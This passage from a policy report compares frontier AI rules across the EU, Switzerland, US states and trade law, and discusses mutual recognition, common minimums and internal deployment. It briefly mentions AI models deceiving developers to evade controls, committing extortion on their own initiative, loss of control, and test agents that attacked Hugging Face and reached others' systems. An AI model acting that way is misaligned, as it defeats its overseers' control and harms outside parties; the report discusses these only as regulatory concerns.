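That history is only partly reassuring. EASA relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing, so on this software two authorities provided little more protection than one. But EASA had the legal power and the engineers to investigate for itself once it had a reason to. Frontier AI laws also depend mainly on the developer's own assessment. A regulator that accepted a foreign approval without the power and technical staff to investigate for itself could end up trusting a developer it had never dealt with.

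### Declaring another country's rules equivalent

An equivalence decision is one-sided. In data protection, the European Commission decides whether companies may send personal data from the EU to another country without extra safeguards. It compares that country's law and practice with the EU's, including how much access intelligence agencies have to the data and whether Europeans can seek a remedy. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Before adopting the decision, the Commission obtains an opinion from Europe's data protection authorities and the approval of the member states. It must review the decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it. The EU's Court of Justice can also annul it.

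The Court has annulled two such decisions for the United States. The first, Safe Harbour, was adopted in July 2000 and let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, challenged Facebook's transfers after Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of American surveillance, and the Court annulled Safe Harbour on 6 October 2015. The Commission adopted a replacement, the Privacy Shield, in July 2016. The Court annulled it on 16 July 2020, finding that American surveillance law went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective remedy against it. The more than 5,000 companies relying on the Privacy Shield immediately had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

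The third decision, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, depends on an order in which President Biden limited surveillance and provided for a new court to review complaints. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. The court judged the situation as it stood in 2023, before President Trump removed three members of the American board that monitors some of the order's safeguards. Those removals, in January 2025, left the board without a quorum. A president can also revoke the order itself, so the safeguards are less secure than they would be in a statute.

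But equivalence decisions can last. The Commission adopted one for Switzerland on the same day as Safe Harbour, and that decision is still in force. Unlike the United States, Switzerland has a general data protection law much like the EU's.

### Agreeing to keep the rules aligned

In December 2024, the EU and Switzerland finished negotiating a package based on dynamic alignment in selected fields, including the recognition of industrial products. When the EU changes a law in one of those fields, a joint committee adds the change to the agreement. The committee compares the texts of the laws each time, so it does not have to judge afresh whether two different systems achieve the same result. Each side supervises compliance in its own territory, and either can terminate the agreement.

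Swiss experts may contribute while the Commission drafts a law, and Switzerland can still refuse the law, including by referendum. If it does, the EU may take compensatory measures, but they must be proportionate. An arbitration panel settles disputes and refers questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. This arrangement is very close to rule-taking, though it applies to fewer fields than the EEA. Switzerland's parliament, and probably its voters, must approve the package before it takes effect. The EU and the UK also chose dynamic alignment for linking their carbon markets.

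Such an update can fail even when the two sides' rules match. The EU and Switzerland had accepted each other's certificates for medical devices since 2002, but their agreement had to be updated to refer to a new EU regulation that began to apply on 26 May 2021. Switzerland had already rewritten its own rules to match. The EU declined to update the agreement without progress on a wider treaty about how Switzerland would follow EU law and settle disputes. The Swiss government broke off talks on that treaty on the day the regulation began to apply.

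Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint a representative in the EU and change their labels, and the EU stopped accepting new certificates from Swiss bodies. Switzerland kept accepting European certificates because its hospitals needed the devices. In 2022 its parliament also told the government to open the market to devices with American approval.

### What made recognition last

The medicines agreement stalled at first because the FDA doubted that all European inspectors worked to its standard. A bad certification strained the aviation agreement. Regulators could deal with both problems themselves by assessing each other more carefully and doing more of their own checks.

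They had no such remedy in the other two fields. Safe Harbour and the Privacy Shield failed mainly because of surveillance laws that the American officials running the schemes did not control. Swiss medical devices lost recognition in a dispute about treaties and courts, although the safety rules matched. Four well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that competent regulators alone cannot protect an agreement from a political dispute.

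An agreement on frontier AI would be exposed to such disputes, because governments treat these models as a national security issue. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An order like that could prevent European evaluators from examining a model, whatever the two sides' safety regulators had agreed.

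Under the medicines agreement, the FDA recognised inspectorates, so a factory that opens in France tomorrow is covered without a new negotiation. For frontier AI, it would similarly be more practical to recognise the organisations that carry out evaluations than to approve each evaluation separately, because new models appear so often that separate approvals would always be behind.

### What the AI Act allows

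The AI Act provides for recognising foreign testing bodies, but this provision is of little use for frontier models. It concerns notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU governments authorise to certify products. Under *Article 39*, a body from outside the EU may do the same work if its country has an agreement with the EU. The foreign body must meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

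This is the modest kind of recognition, because the foreign body would certify systems against the AI Act, not its own country's law. The policy behind it is in the European Commission's *Recital 127*, which says the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries, in line with the EU's WTO commitments on technical barriers to trade.

Article 39 is in the Act's chapter on high-risk AI systems, which sometimes requires certification by an outside body, known as a notified body. A company that sells AI for a medical device may already need a notified body under the law on medical devices, and some biometric systems need one under the AI Act itself. Even in this chapter, though, developers of most other high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, may assess their own compliance. Foreign bodies also have little to certify yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk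 rules.

The Act does not provide for certification of frontier models, so there is no notified body that a foreign organisation could replace. The Code of Practice also treats models separately from AI systems, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Nor does the Act let the Commission declare another country's frontier law equivalent. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to recognise American or British oversight of these models.

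### Switzerland's choice

On 12 February 2025 the Swiss government decided against copying the AI Act, although Switzerland already has arrangements for recognition in other products and so might seem the natural country to try it for AI. The government plans to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it signed the following month. It wants to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible and reserve general rules for matters that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection.

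The Swiss government gave its justice ministry until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft AI bill for public consultation. After the consultation, parliament has to debate the bill and voters can demand a referendum, so the law is probably still years away.

This choice gives Switzerland more freedom but makes recognition harder. The EU would probably expect Swiss rules on high-risk AI to match its own, as it does for other products. Under Article 39, a Swiss testing body could certify systems against the EU's rules even if Switzerland had no equivalent law. That would still require an agreement with the EU, and such agreements can easily stall, as the quarrel over medical devices shows. Even an agreement would not give Swiss officials access to what the AI Office learns about frontier models.

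### Offering a European safety report in California

Suppose an American developer with revenue of several billion dollars has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has signed the EU Code of Practice. It has given the AI Office a safety framework, which explains how the company manages risk in general, and a model report, which applies that framework to the new model. The company would like to submit the same documents in California instead of writing new ones.

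California's law does not allow this substitution. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow only federal rules in place of the state's, and only for incident reporting. The federal rules must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and the Office must withdraw its approval if that changes.

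New York's law has the same limits. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that relies on federal rules must also send the state a copy of each incident report. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Its clause extends to risk mitigation and audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but it too covers only federal rules.

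These clauses are small-scale equivalence decisions. A state legislature could extend them to foreign rules by amending its own law, without signing anything with the EU, though the White House would probably object.

Until one does, the company can still reuse what it has written. California accepts the required information as part of a larger document, such as the "system card" that developers often publish with a new model. METR, a research organisation, has drafted a single sample framework, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on California's law. The table compares the duties, based on the Californian statute and *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026).

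| Duty | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Do the European documents cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Write one, follow it and give it to the AI Office | Write one, follow it and publish it | Mostly, if the company publishes the framework and covers every topic on California's list |
| **Risks to assess** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; evasion of control | Partly; the company must add serious crimes |
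| **Report on a new model** | Detailed report to the AI Office | Public report by the day of release, with summaries of the risk assessments | Partly; the company must publish summaries and add details such as languages and intended uses |
| **Outside evaluators** | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used them | Yes, once the summary is public |
| **Security of the weights** | Protect at least against insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state | Describe the company's own measures and follow them | Yes, if the published framework describes them |
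| **Incidents** | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No; a separate report to a different authority |
| **Internal use of models** | No separate regular filing | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | No |
| **Whistleblowers** | No retaliation; yearly reminder of the company's policy | No retaliation; notice of rights; anonymous reporting channel | No; the company has to set these up |

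CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. But the table has several exceptions, so a company that complies with the EU rules does not automatically comply with California's. For example, Californian law explicitly addresses a model committing extortion on its own initiative, while a European risk assessment might deal with this only indirectly.

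The mismatch is clearest in incident reporting. If a developer loses control of its model and someone dies, the Code allows ten days for the first report to the AI Office. A report sent on the tenth day would meet California's 15-day limit but would be a week late for New York, where the limit will be 72 hours.

The regimes also differ over what counts as an incident. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the company has five days to tell the EU's AI Office, but California's rule on stolen weights applies only if the theft leads to death or injury. California does require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The European deadlines depend on harm that has occurred, so deception that hasn't caused harm might not trigger one.

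Illinois adds a requirement that European paperwork will not meet. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The Code's outside evaluators test the model instead. A company can also do without them if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts.

A company can also try to reuse its California work in the EU, where the law is more flexible. According to Kodama and Chen, the Commission's guidelines suggest that companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, compare their measures with those in the Code. A developer could base this gap analysis on the framework it wrote for California. The AI Office would then judge the case individually and might ask for more information than it asks of signatories.

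Most of the expensive work therefore already carries over from one regime to the other. The company tests its model once, protects the weights once and describes both in documents that it can adapt. It mainly has to repeat filings and meet separate deadlines, which costs a firm of this size very little. Recognition saves much more in medicines, where each duplicate inspection means sending a team to a factory. The case for recognition in AI would become stronger if several governments began to demand their own evaluations, each with separate access to the model.

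### One report for several regulators

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, wants to prevent that duplication without waiting for governments to recognise each other's rules. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes a standard summary for every evaluation. It would state:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested;
- who they were and how much access they had, from ordinary use to full inspection of the model's inner workings;
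- how they tried to bring out its dangerous capabilities;
- which statistical methods they used;
- which hazards they covered, and the known limitations of the tests.

A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read the summary and decide whether the evaluation met the regulator's own standard. It would not need to commission another evaluation if the standard was met, and would otherwise at least know what was missing. Governments would have to agree only on the minimum contents of a report, and each could still decide how safe a model must be.

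Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish such a template before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. He also called on the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members include the EU, the UK, the United States and Japan, to agree on its minimum contents. Part of his argument is that developers will use one set of documents everywhere, even where no law requires it, if that is cheaper than producing five.

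One objection is that a standard form could push evaluators towards standard tests, even though different methods can reveal different risks. Christoph accepts that variety is valuable but answers that his template would standardise only how evaluators report results. This is reasonable, but a form with set boxes for hazards may still influence which hazards evaluators look for. He also concedes that countries hoping to build their own AI industry may prefer a domestic system, even at a higher price, because it trains local evaluators.

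The template would help with only some of the differences between the EU's rules and California's. It could make the evaluation section of a model report usable in both places, but it would not change the deadlines for reporting incidents or replace California's regular summaries on internal use. A regulator would still have to decide whether to believe the results, which depends on how reliable the tests are and who ran them.

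For that reason, the most useful part of the plan may be its smaller proposal on outside evaluators. Christoph suggests minimum working conditions for them, covering independence and access, and an accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months. The FDA and its European counterparts needed a list of inspectorates they trusted before they could stop repeating each other's work. Accreditation would start such a list for AI regulators, although there are still few qualified evaluators.

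## The case for a common minimum and national discretion above it

Christoph's template would commit governments only to the contents of a report, whereas a common minimum would add a few safety duties, such as checking a model for the most serious dangers before release.

The case for a common minimum concerns duties that governments would choose to accept. WTO rules are also a kind of minimum, but they bind governments even without an agreement on AI.

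The United States rejects mandatory licensing, the European Union can fine developers, and China controls what chatbots may say. None of them would adopt another's system, but all three would suffer if a model helped someone spread a disease, or if AI agents escaped from a laboratory and attacked networks abroad. They can agree on a common minimum of looking for these dangers and warning each other about accidents, even if they disagree about privacy and free speech.

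A short list also lets negotiators deal with the worst risks first. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and it covers products as different as hiring software and toys. Negotiators who leave such matters to national parliaments can concentrate on the few dangers that cross borders. Above the minimum, countries can try different rules and learn from each other's mistakes.

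The drawback is that the easiest minimum to agree on requires only what everyone already does. A common minimum is worth having only if it makes some developer do something that no law now requires of it.

### What applies if governments agree nothing about AI

The EU, the United States and China all belong to the WTO, so its agreements bind all three. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers rules for goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services.

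Suppose Canada required every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to pass a test in a Canadian laboratory before release in Canada. Under the TBT agreement, Canada would first have to notify other members of the draft and give them time to comment. Safety and national security are legitimate aims under the agreement, but the WTO's limits on discrimination and unnecessary trade restrictions would still apply. An American developer could also object to having to use a Canadian laboratory, because members must accept foreign test results whenever possible if they are satisfied that the tests give equivalent assurance.

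The threshold might also lead to a complaint of discrimination. The Canadian company Cohere builds general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below 10^26 FLOP, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A rule that in practice affects only foreign companies invites such a complaint even if its text never mentions nationality. To answer it, Canada would need evidence that models above the threshold are more dangerous.

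The TBT agreement may not cover frontier models. A robot with a model inside it is a good, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, rejects classifying generative AI as a good in general and analyses national AI rules under GATS instead.

The EU notified its draft AI Act under the TBT agreement in November 2021. The following March, China objected that the draft gave regulators access to source code. The EU replied that regulators needed the code to check high-risk systems and would have to make a reasoned request for it. The final law kept the power, with conditions. The draft did not yet include duties for general-purpose models, so the exchange gives little indication of how WTO members would treat such duties.

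Under GATS, a country that has promised to open a service sector generally may not favour domestic suppliers in it or limit the number of suppliers. Antigua used these rules to challenge American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body treated a ban on remote betting as a quota of zero. It accepted that the United States could restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found that the country had not shown it applied its rules equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A government that took a foreign frontier model off the market could similarly argue that it was protecting human life, as long as it held domestic models to the same standard.

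The rules on trade in goods and on trade in services both have security exceptions. A government may withhold information, which could include the results of classified model tests, if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It may also restrict trade to protect those interests, but only in connection with nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or other emergency in international relations.

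A group of WTO members copied these exceptions into a draft agreement on electronic commerce. Bot Populi's *What Does Trade Have to Do with AI Regulation* criticises them as extremely limited. That is a fair reading of the text, because a government that fears, in peacetime, that a model could help someone grow a pathogen cannot easily invoke exceptions for nuclear material, arms or war. Powerful members have more room in practice. In 2022 WTO panels rejected the security defence that the United States gave for its steel and aluminium tariffs, but the rulings never took effect because the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has lacked the judges to hear any appeal since December 2019.

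If Canada had no law on frontier models, a developer could release an untested one there, and no WTO member would have grounds to complain.

The TBT agreement could still help a chosen minimum spread. Members must generally base their technical rules on any relevant international standards. If a rule follows such a standard and has a legitimate aim, WTO judges presume that it does not obstruct trade unnecessarily. An international safety standard for frontier models would therefore give small countries that follow it some protection against a trade complaint, provided the agreement covers these models.

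### Source-code clauses

Some newer trade agreements limit regulators more directly by barring governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition for selling its software. Companies want this protection because a government might pass the code to a domestic rival.

Regulators usually keep some access to code. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, a regulator or court may require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. So a Canadian regulator could probably inspect an American model's code after an accident. A Canadian law that made every developer hand over its code before each launch would be much harder to defend, because the agreement allows access only for specific cases. The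 EU–UK trade agreement has exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators responsible for the safety of users online.

Officials evaluating a frontier model may need its weights more than its source code. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, point out that digital trade chapters do not mention weights, safety documents or audits. A regulator could argue that weights are not source code because they are produced by training rather than written by a programmer. A company might answer that some clauses also protect algorithms, so a careful drafter would specify in the treaty whether these protections cover weights.

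Governments could also use trade agreements to set a minimum. Kushe and Mugdha want trading partners to notify each other of AI safety incidents, and want future agreements to confirm that regulators may ask about a system's security. Such terms would be new. They count only 18 trade agreements that deal with AI at all, and most of the AI provisions in these are promises to try to cooperate.

Support for strict source-code clauses has also weakened. In October 2023 the United States stopped backing such a clause in the WTO talks on electronic commerce, and the text negotiators released in July 2024 does not contain one.

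### The minimums that already exist

The most formal attempt at a common minimum is the AI convention that Switzerland plans to ratify, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The convention requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use. Each party must also report periodically to a conference of all the parties and appoint an independent body to oversee compliance at home. Article 22 allows any party to give people wider protection, so the convention is formally a minimum.

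The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* sets loose duties for companies. Governments must apply the convention to public authorities, but for private companies they may choose between its principles and "other appropriate measures". The convention's entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act, so its ratification probably adds nothing to what frontier developers must already do there.

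Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private activity to limit the convention's effect. The word "exemptions" is slightly too strong, because governments must address risks from private activity, though they have great freedom in how they do so.

The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test might fall under that exception because they reached other people's systems, but a laboratory's ordinary work on an unreleased model would not. Governments must still exchange relevant information about serious risks that arise in research, which may be the convention's most useful duty for frontier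 AI.

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the UK and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are. China has not signed, although LexBlog notes that any country may join with unanimous approval.

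According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. A government improves its reputation by signing and does not have to change its laws until it ratifies. Portfolio adds that signatories must still avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. It suggests that some governments may hesitate because the conference could gradually develop common expectations of them.

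Voluntary schemes deal with frontier models more directly. In October 2023 the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Outsiders can compare the answers because every company gets the same questions. However, a company may decline to take part, and no inspector verifies what it writes.

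Companies promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each signatory promised to define the level at which risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The 20 signatories include the Chinese company Zhipu AI, so American and Chinese developers can sign the same text. However, several companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their safety frameworks.

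The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have more experience of outside checks. Under their standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, an independent auditor can certify the way an organisation manages AI. The auditor looks at matters such as who is responsible for risk and how the organisation corrects mistakes, so a developer could be certified without anyone finding out whether its newest model can help build a weapon.

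| | Content | Participants | Legal force | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Council of Europe convention** | Risk management and remedies for AI in general | 21 signatories, without China | Binding after ratification, but not yet in force | National oversight bodies; reports to a conference of parties |
| **G7 reporting framework** | Public answers about risk, testing and security | Companies that choose to report | Voluntary | Readers can compare answers; no independent audit |
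| **Seoul commitments** | Limits on intolerable risk; a published safety framework | 20 companies, including Chinese ones | Voluntary | Public scrutiny |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Management procedures for AI | Any organisation | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Independent auditors, if the organisation seeks a certificate |

No existing minimum combines duties specific to frontier models, legal force and outside checking.

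### How far national rules already agree

Governments could draw the contents of a minimum from existing frameworks. CSIS compared nine: six American state bills (some of them now law), the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found the same four measures in all nine: developers write a safety framework and keep it up to date, assess each model's dangerous capabilities, take steps to reduce the risk, and publish the framework, sometimes in redacted form.

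This is weaker evidence of international agreement than nine independent frameworks would be. Six of the frameworks are from one country, and their drafters worked on similar bills at about the same time. A seventh is a company's proposal, and an eighth is a set of company promises. CSIS also observes that the toughest state bills failed, while bills closer to what the industry already did became law. So these four measures would be easy to agree on, partly because large developers have already accepted them.

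The agreement does not extend to duties that would give outsiders more control. Legislators in New York and California considered compulsory outside evaluation and then removed it from their bills, though Illinois adopted a version. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, and none of the newer bills includes that requirement.

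Laws with the same four headings can also cover different dangers. The current American bills define a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage or a death toll above a threshold that ranges from 50 to 100, while the EU also counts harms such as disruption of infrastructure. A cyberattack that closed a region's hospitals for a day and killed 20 people could count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall below the American thresholds.

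Schwab and colleagues looked beyond the United States. They studied 19 countries and the EU, which they call "middle powers" because they carry weight in AI policy but are not home to any frontier developer. In June and July 2026 they searched official texts for four kinds of provision:

- assessment of risks to a whole sector or society;
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them;
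- prohibitions, and ways to detect breaches;
- reporting of serious incidents.

Researchers who searched 20 jurisdictions found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They recorded a gap as a result when a search found nothing, and had outside experts check each country's findings. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions of at least three kinds, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

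Binding duties to assess risk were almost as rare. Only the EU and South Korea imposed them on providers across the whole economy. Brazil's binding rules applied to courts that use AI and people who distribute synthetic election material, and Australia's applied to internet services. Among all provisions that called for a risk assessment, fewer than a quarter required anyone to share the result with a named authority.

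Schwab and colleagues chose the countries in their study deliberately, so the percentages are not representative of the world. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. They counted each relevant section of a document as one provision, so a long guideline can count for more than a short statute. But the finding about evaluation duties depends much less on these choices, because one binding duty anywhere outside the EU would have disproved it.

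Most of these countries therefore share a vocabulary for overseeing AI but have put few duties on developers, so a binding minimum would add real obligations to their law. Its effect would depend on whether foreign developers complied. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, doubts that middle powers can constrain those developers. He thinks these governments should concentrate on how people and companies use AI.

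A minimum would change more in the United States, where federal oversight is voluntary, and in China, whose main rules do not cover models that a company keeps to itself.

### Binding duties in return for access

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva in July 2026, proposes such a minimum. A binding treaty would cover only two dangers: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on test methods and incident reports, and keep full freedom over everything else, from content rules to industrial policy.

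The treaty would cover models trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that were also much more capable than earlier models. That compute threshold is 10 to 100 times the EU's, so the treaty would apply to very few models. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. The duties would depend on what a model can do, regardless of who built it, which should make them easier for rivals to accept.

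The model for this plan is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra requirements for banks whose collapse could endanger the world's finances, and left other banks to national rules. This is a good precedent for a narrow scope but a poor one for a binding treaty, because the Basel Committee, which wrote the capital standards, cannot impose them, and each country puts them into its own law. The standards also did not prevent the collapse in March 2023 of Credit Suisse, one of the banks subject to the extra requirements.

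Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject obligations on extreme risks if the leading countries appear to be keeping the technology for themselves. He therefore proposes negotiating safety and access together. Richer countries would help others adapt open models, whose weights anyone can download, to local languages and needs. They would also support shared regional computing centres and fund new open models as public goods.

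He takes this bargain from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons, and he warns that many developing countries think they never received their share. The comparison is also weak because countries without nuclear weapons offered something in return when they gave up the right to build them. Under the AI plan, the countries with frontier developers would accept most of the immediate duties and also pay for much of the access. The promise could win many votes at the United Nations, but it gives the United States and China little extra reason to agree.

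Open models also complicate the bargain, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Most open models would fall below the threshold today, but a cheaper model could become dangerous without crossing it. The plan includes a body to review the threshold but no inspectorate to check compliance. Proposals for an international monitoring body try to fill that gap.

### Would a minimum hold standards down or drive developers away?

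A common minimum becomes a maximum in practice, because once governments have agreed on it, companies can call anything stricter an excessive burden and politicians can claim they have dealt with the problem.

The United States may soon provide an example, because the Trump administration, according to CSIS, wants a light federal law that would override existing and future state AI laws. If Congress turned the four common measures into such a law, Illinois could lose its compulsory audits. A country can prevent this by letting its states or provinces go further, and a treaty can let its parties do so, as Article 22 of the Council of Europe convention does.

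Trade law is harder to guard against. The EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones was stricter than international food standards, and in 1998 the EU lost a WTO case over it. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may exceed such a standard but found that the EU had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and the United States and Canada put retaliatory tariffs on European goods. The case arose under the WTO's agreement on food safety, which has its own rules on scientific evidence, but a country that exceeded an international standard for frontier models could face a similar argument, and evidence about new AI risks is often thin. Negotiators could reduce the danger by stating in the standard that it is a minimum.

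Banking is a more encouraging case, because it shows that a common minimum does not stop a government from going further if it has the power and the political will. In 2015 the US Federal Reserve set extra capital requirements for the largest American banks, generally higher than the Basel minimum.

Developers might also leave for countries with weaker rules. In UNU's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by landing their goods a few miles along the coast. If one country requires demanding stress tests and another does not, a company could gain an advantage by moving to the second.

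Marwala names no AI developer that has done this, and moving frontier development would be hard because it needs huge data centres, a reliable power supply and staff with scarce skills. A company that still wanted to sell in the EU would also gain little, because the AI Act would still apply. Moving would help more with models that a company trains and uses internally, because many rules apply only once it offers a model to customers.

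A common minimum gives companies less reason to move between participating countries, but it cannot stop them from moving to a country that stays out. To address this, Marwala proposes that governments recognise a shared set of core safety standards and make auditable records of a model's training, testing and monitoring a condition of selling it. Others would go further and ban imports of AI from states without an international safety certificate.

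The global minimum tax on large companies, agreed in 2021, shows how participants can put pressure on countries that stay out. If a company pays less than 15% in one country, other countries may collect the difference through a top-up tax, so a tax haven gains less by undercutting them. But in January 2026, after pressure from the US government, the participants agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main top-up taxes. A similar exemption in an agreement on frontier AI would leave out most of the companies it was meant to cover.

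## Whether safety obligations can be separated from market access

The EU can regulate American AI developers that it could not otherwise reach, because they want European customers. But this makes a safety law depend on a commercial decision. A developer that keeps a model off the European market, or uses it only inside the company, may have no safety obligations to the EU, even if the model is more dangerous than any on sale there.

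To separate safety obligations from market access, a bloc would have to make something other than a sale trigger them, give regulators a way to enforce them against companies with no sales to lose, and let countries take part in its safety regime without joining its market.

### What the AI Act attaches its duties to

The AI Act is a market law because of limits on the EU's legal powers. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, puts a better-functioning internal market first among the Act's purposes. The EU has power to harmonise national rules for that market but no general power to regulate dangerous technology. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to help trade. Legislators who wanted common rules on AI safety therefore had good reason to write them as rules for products.

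The duties for frontier models mostly depend on whether a developer places a model on the market. The Act defines this as first making the model available in the EU, according to SpringLex, an unofficial copy of the text. The law firm BCLP says that offering the model as a download, through a cloud service or in a chatbot built on it can count.

Three exclusions protect research:

- The definition of a general-purpose model does not include models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release.
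- The Act does not apply to models or systems that someone develops and uses solely for scientific research.
- It also does not apply to research, testing or development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions, as Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 2 shows.

Under Recital 25, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act also should not apply to commercial, product-oriented research and testing until the product is put on the market or into use.

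When a company releases a model in the EU, some of its duties cover the period before release. The Code of Practice asks signatories to assess risks throughout the model's life, including during development. So a developer has to look for dangers while training a model only if it plans to sell that model in Europe.

A company can also opt out on purpose. The law firm Weil advises American developers to exclude use in the EU in their contracts if they want to avoid the Act. BCLP explains that if a company in Berlin then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Berlin company becomes the model's provider. It would have to answer for the safety of a model it did not train and may be unable to inspect. Meta took a similar step in 2024, when its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta was objecting mainly to data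 protection law, but the same kind of licence would also let a developer avoid the AI Act.

### Models that stay inside the company

Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A developer may never release some models, and may use its best ones to help build their successors.

Weil reads the Act as generally not covering a model that a company uses only internally. This reading relies on Recital 97, which exempts purely internal use if the model is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. These conditions could rule out the exemption for much internal use. For example, a model that writes much of the code for its successor is arguably essential to a product.

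Pistillo of Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, thinks the Act covers most internal use. His argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which is a model combined with software that lets it do things such as run code or search files. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. According to Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. An internal coding agent would therefore bring its underlying model under the Act even if the developer had no customers. The exemption for scientific research would not apply, because designing the next commercial model is product-oriented research.

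Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's internal use of a weak, specialised system but not of its most capable general-purpose model.

That is a good reason to want the law to cover internal use, but weaker evidence that it does. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and Article 2 mentions putting systems into service but not putting general-purpose models into service. The phrase "own use in the Union" is also hard to apply to a system that engineers use only in San Francisco. Pistillo considers whether it would be enough for the system's output to be used in the EU, and accepts that the whole question is open. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

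### The Hugging Face breach under the AI Act

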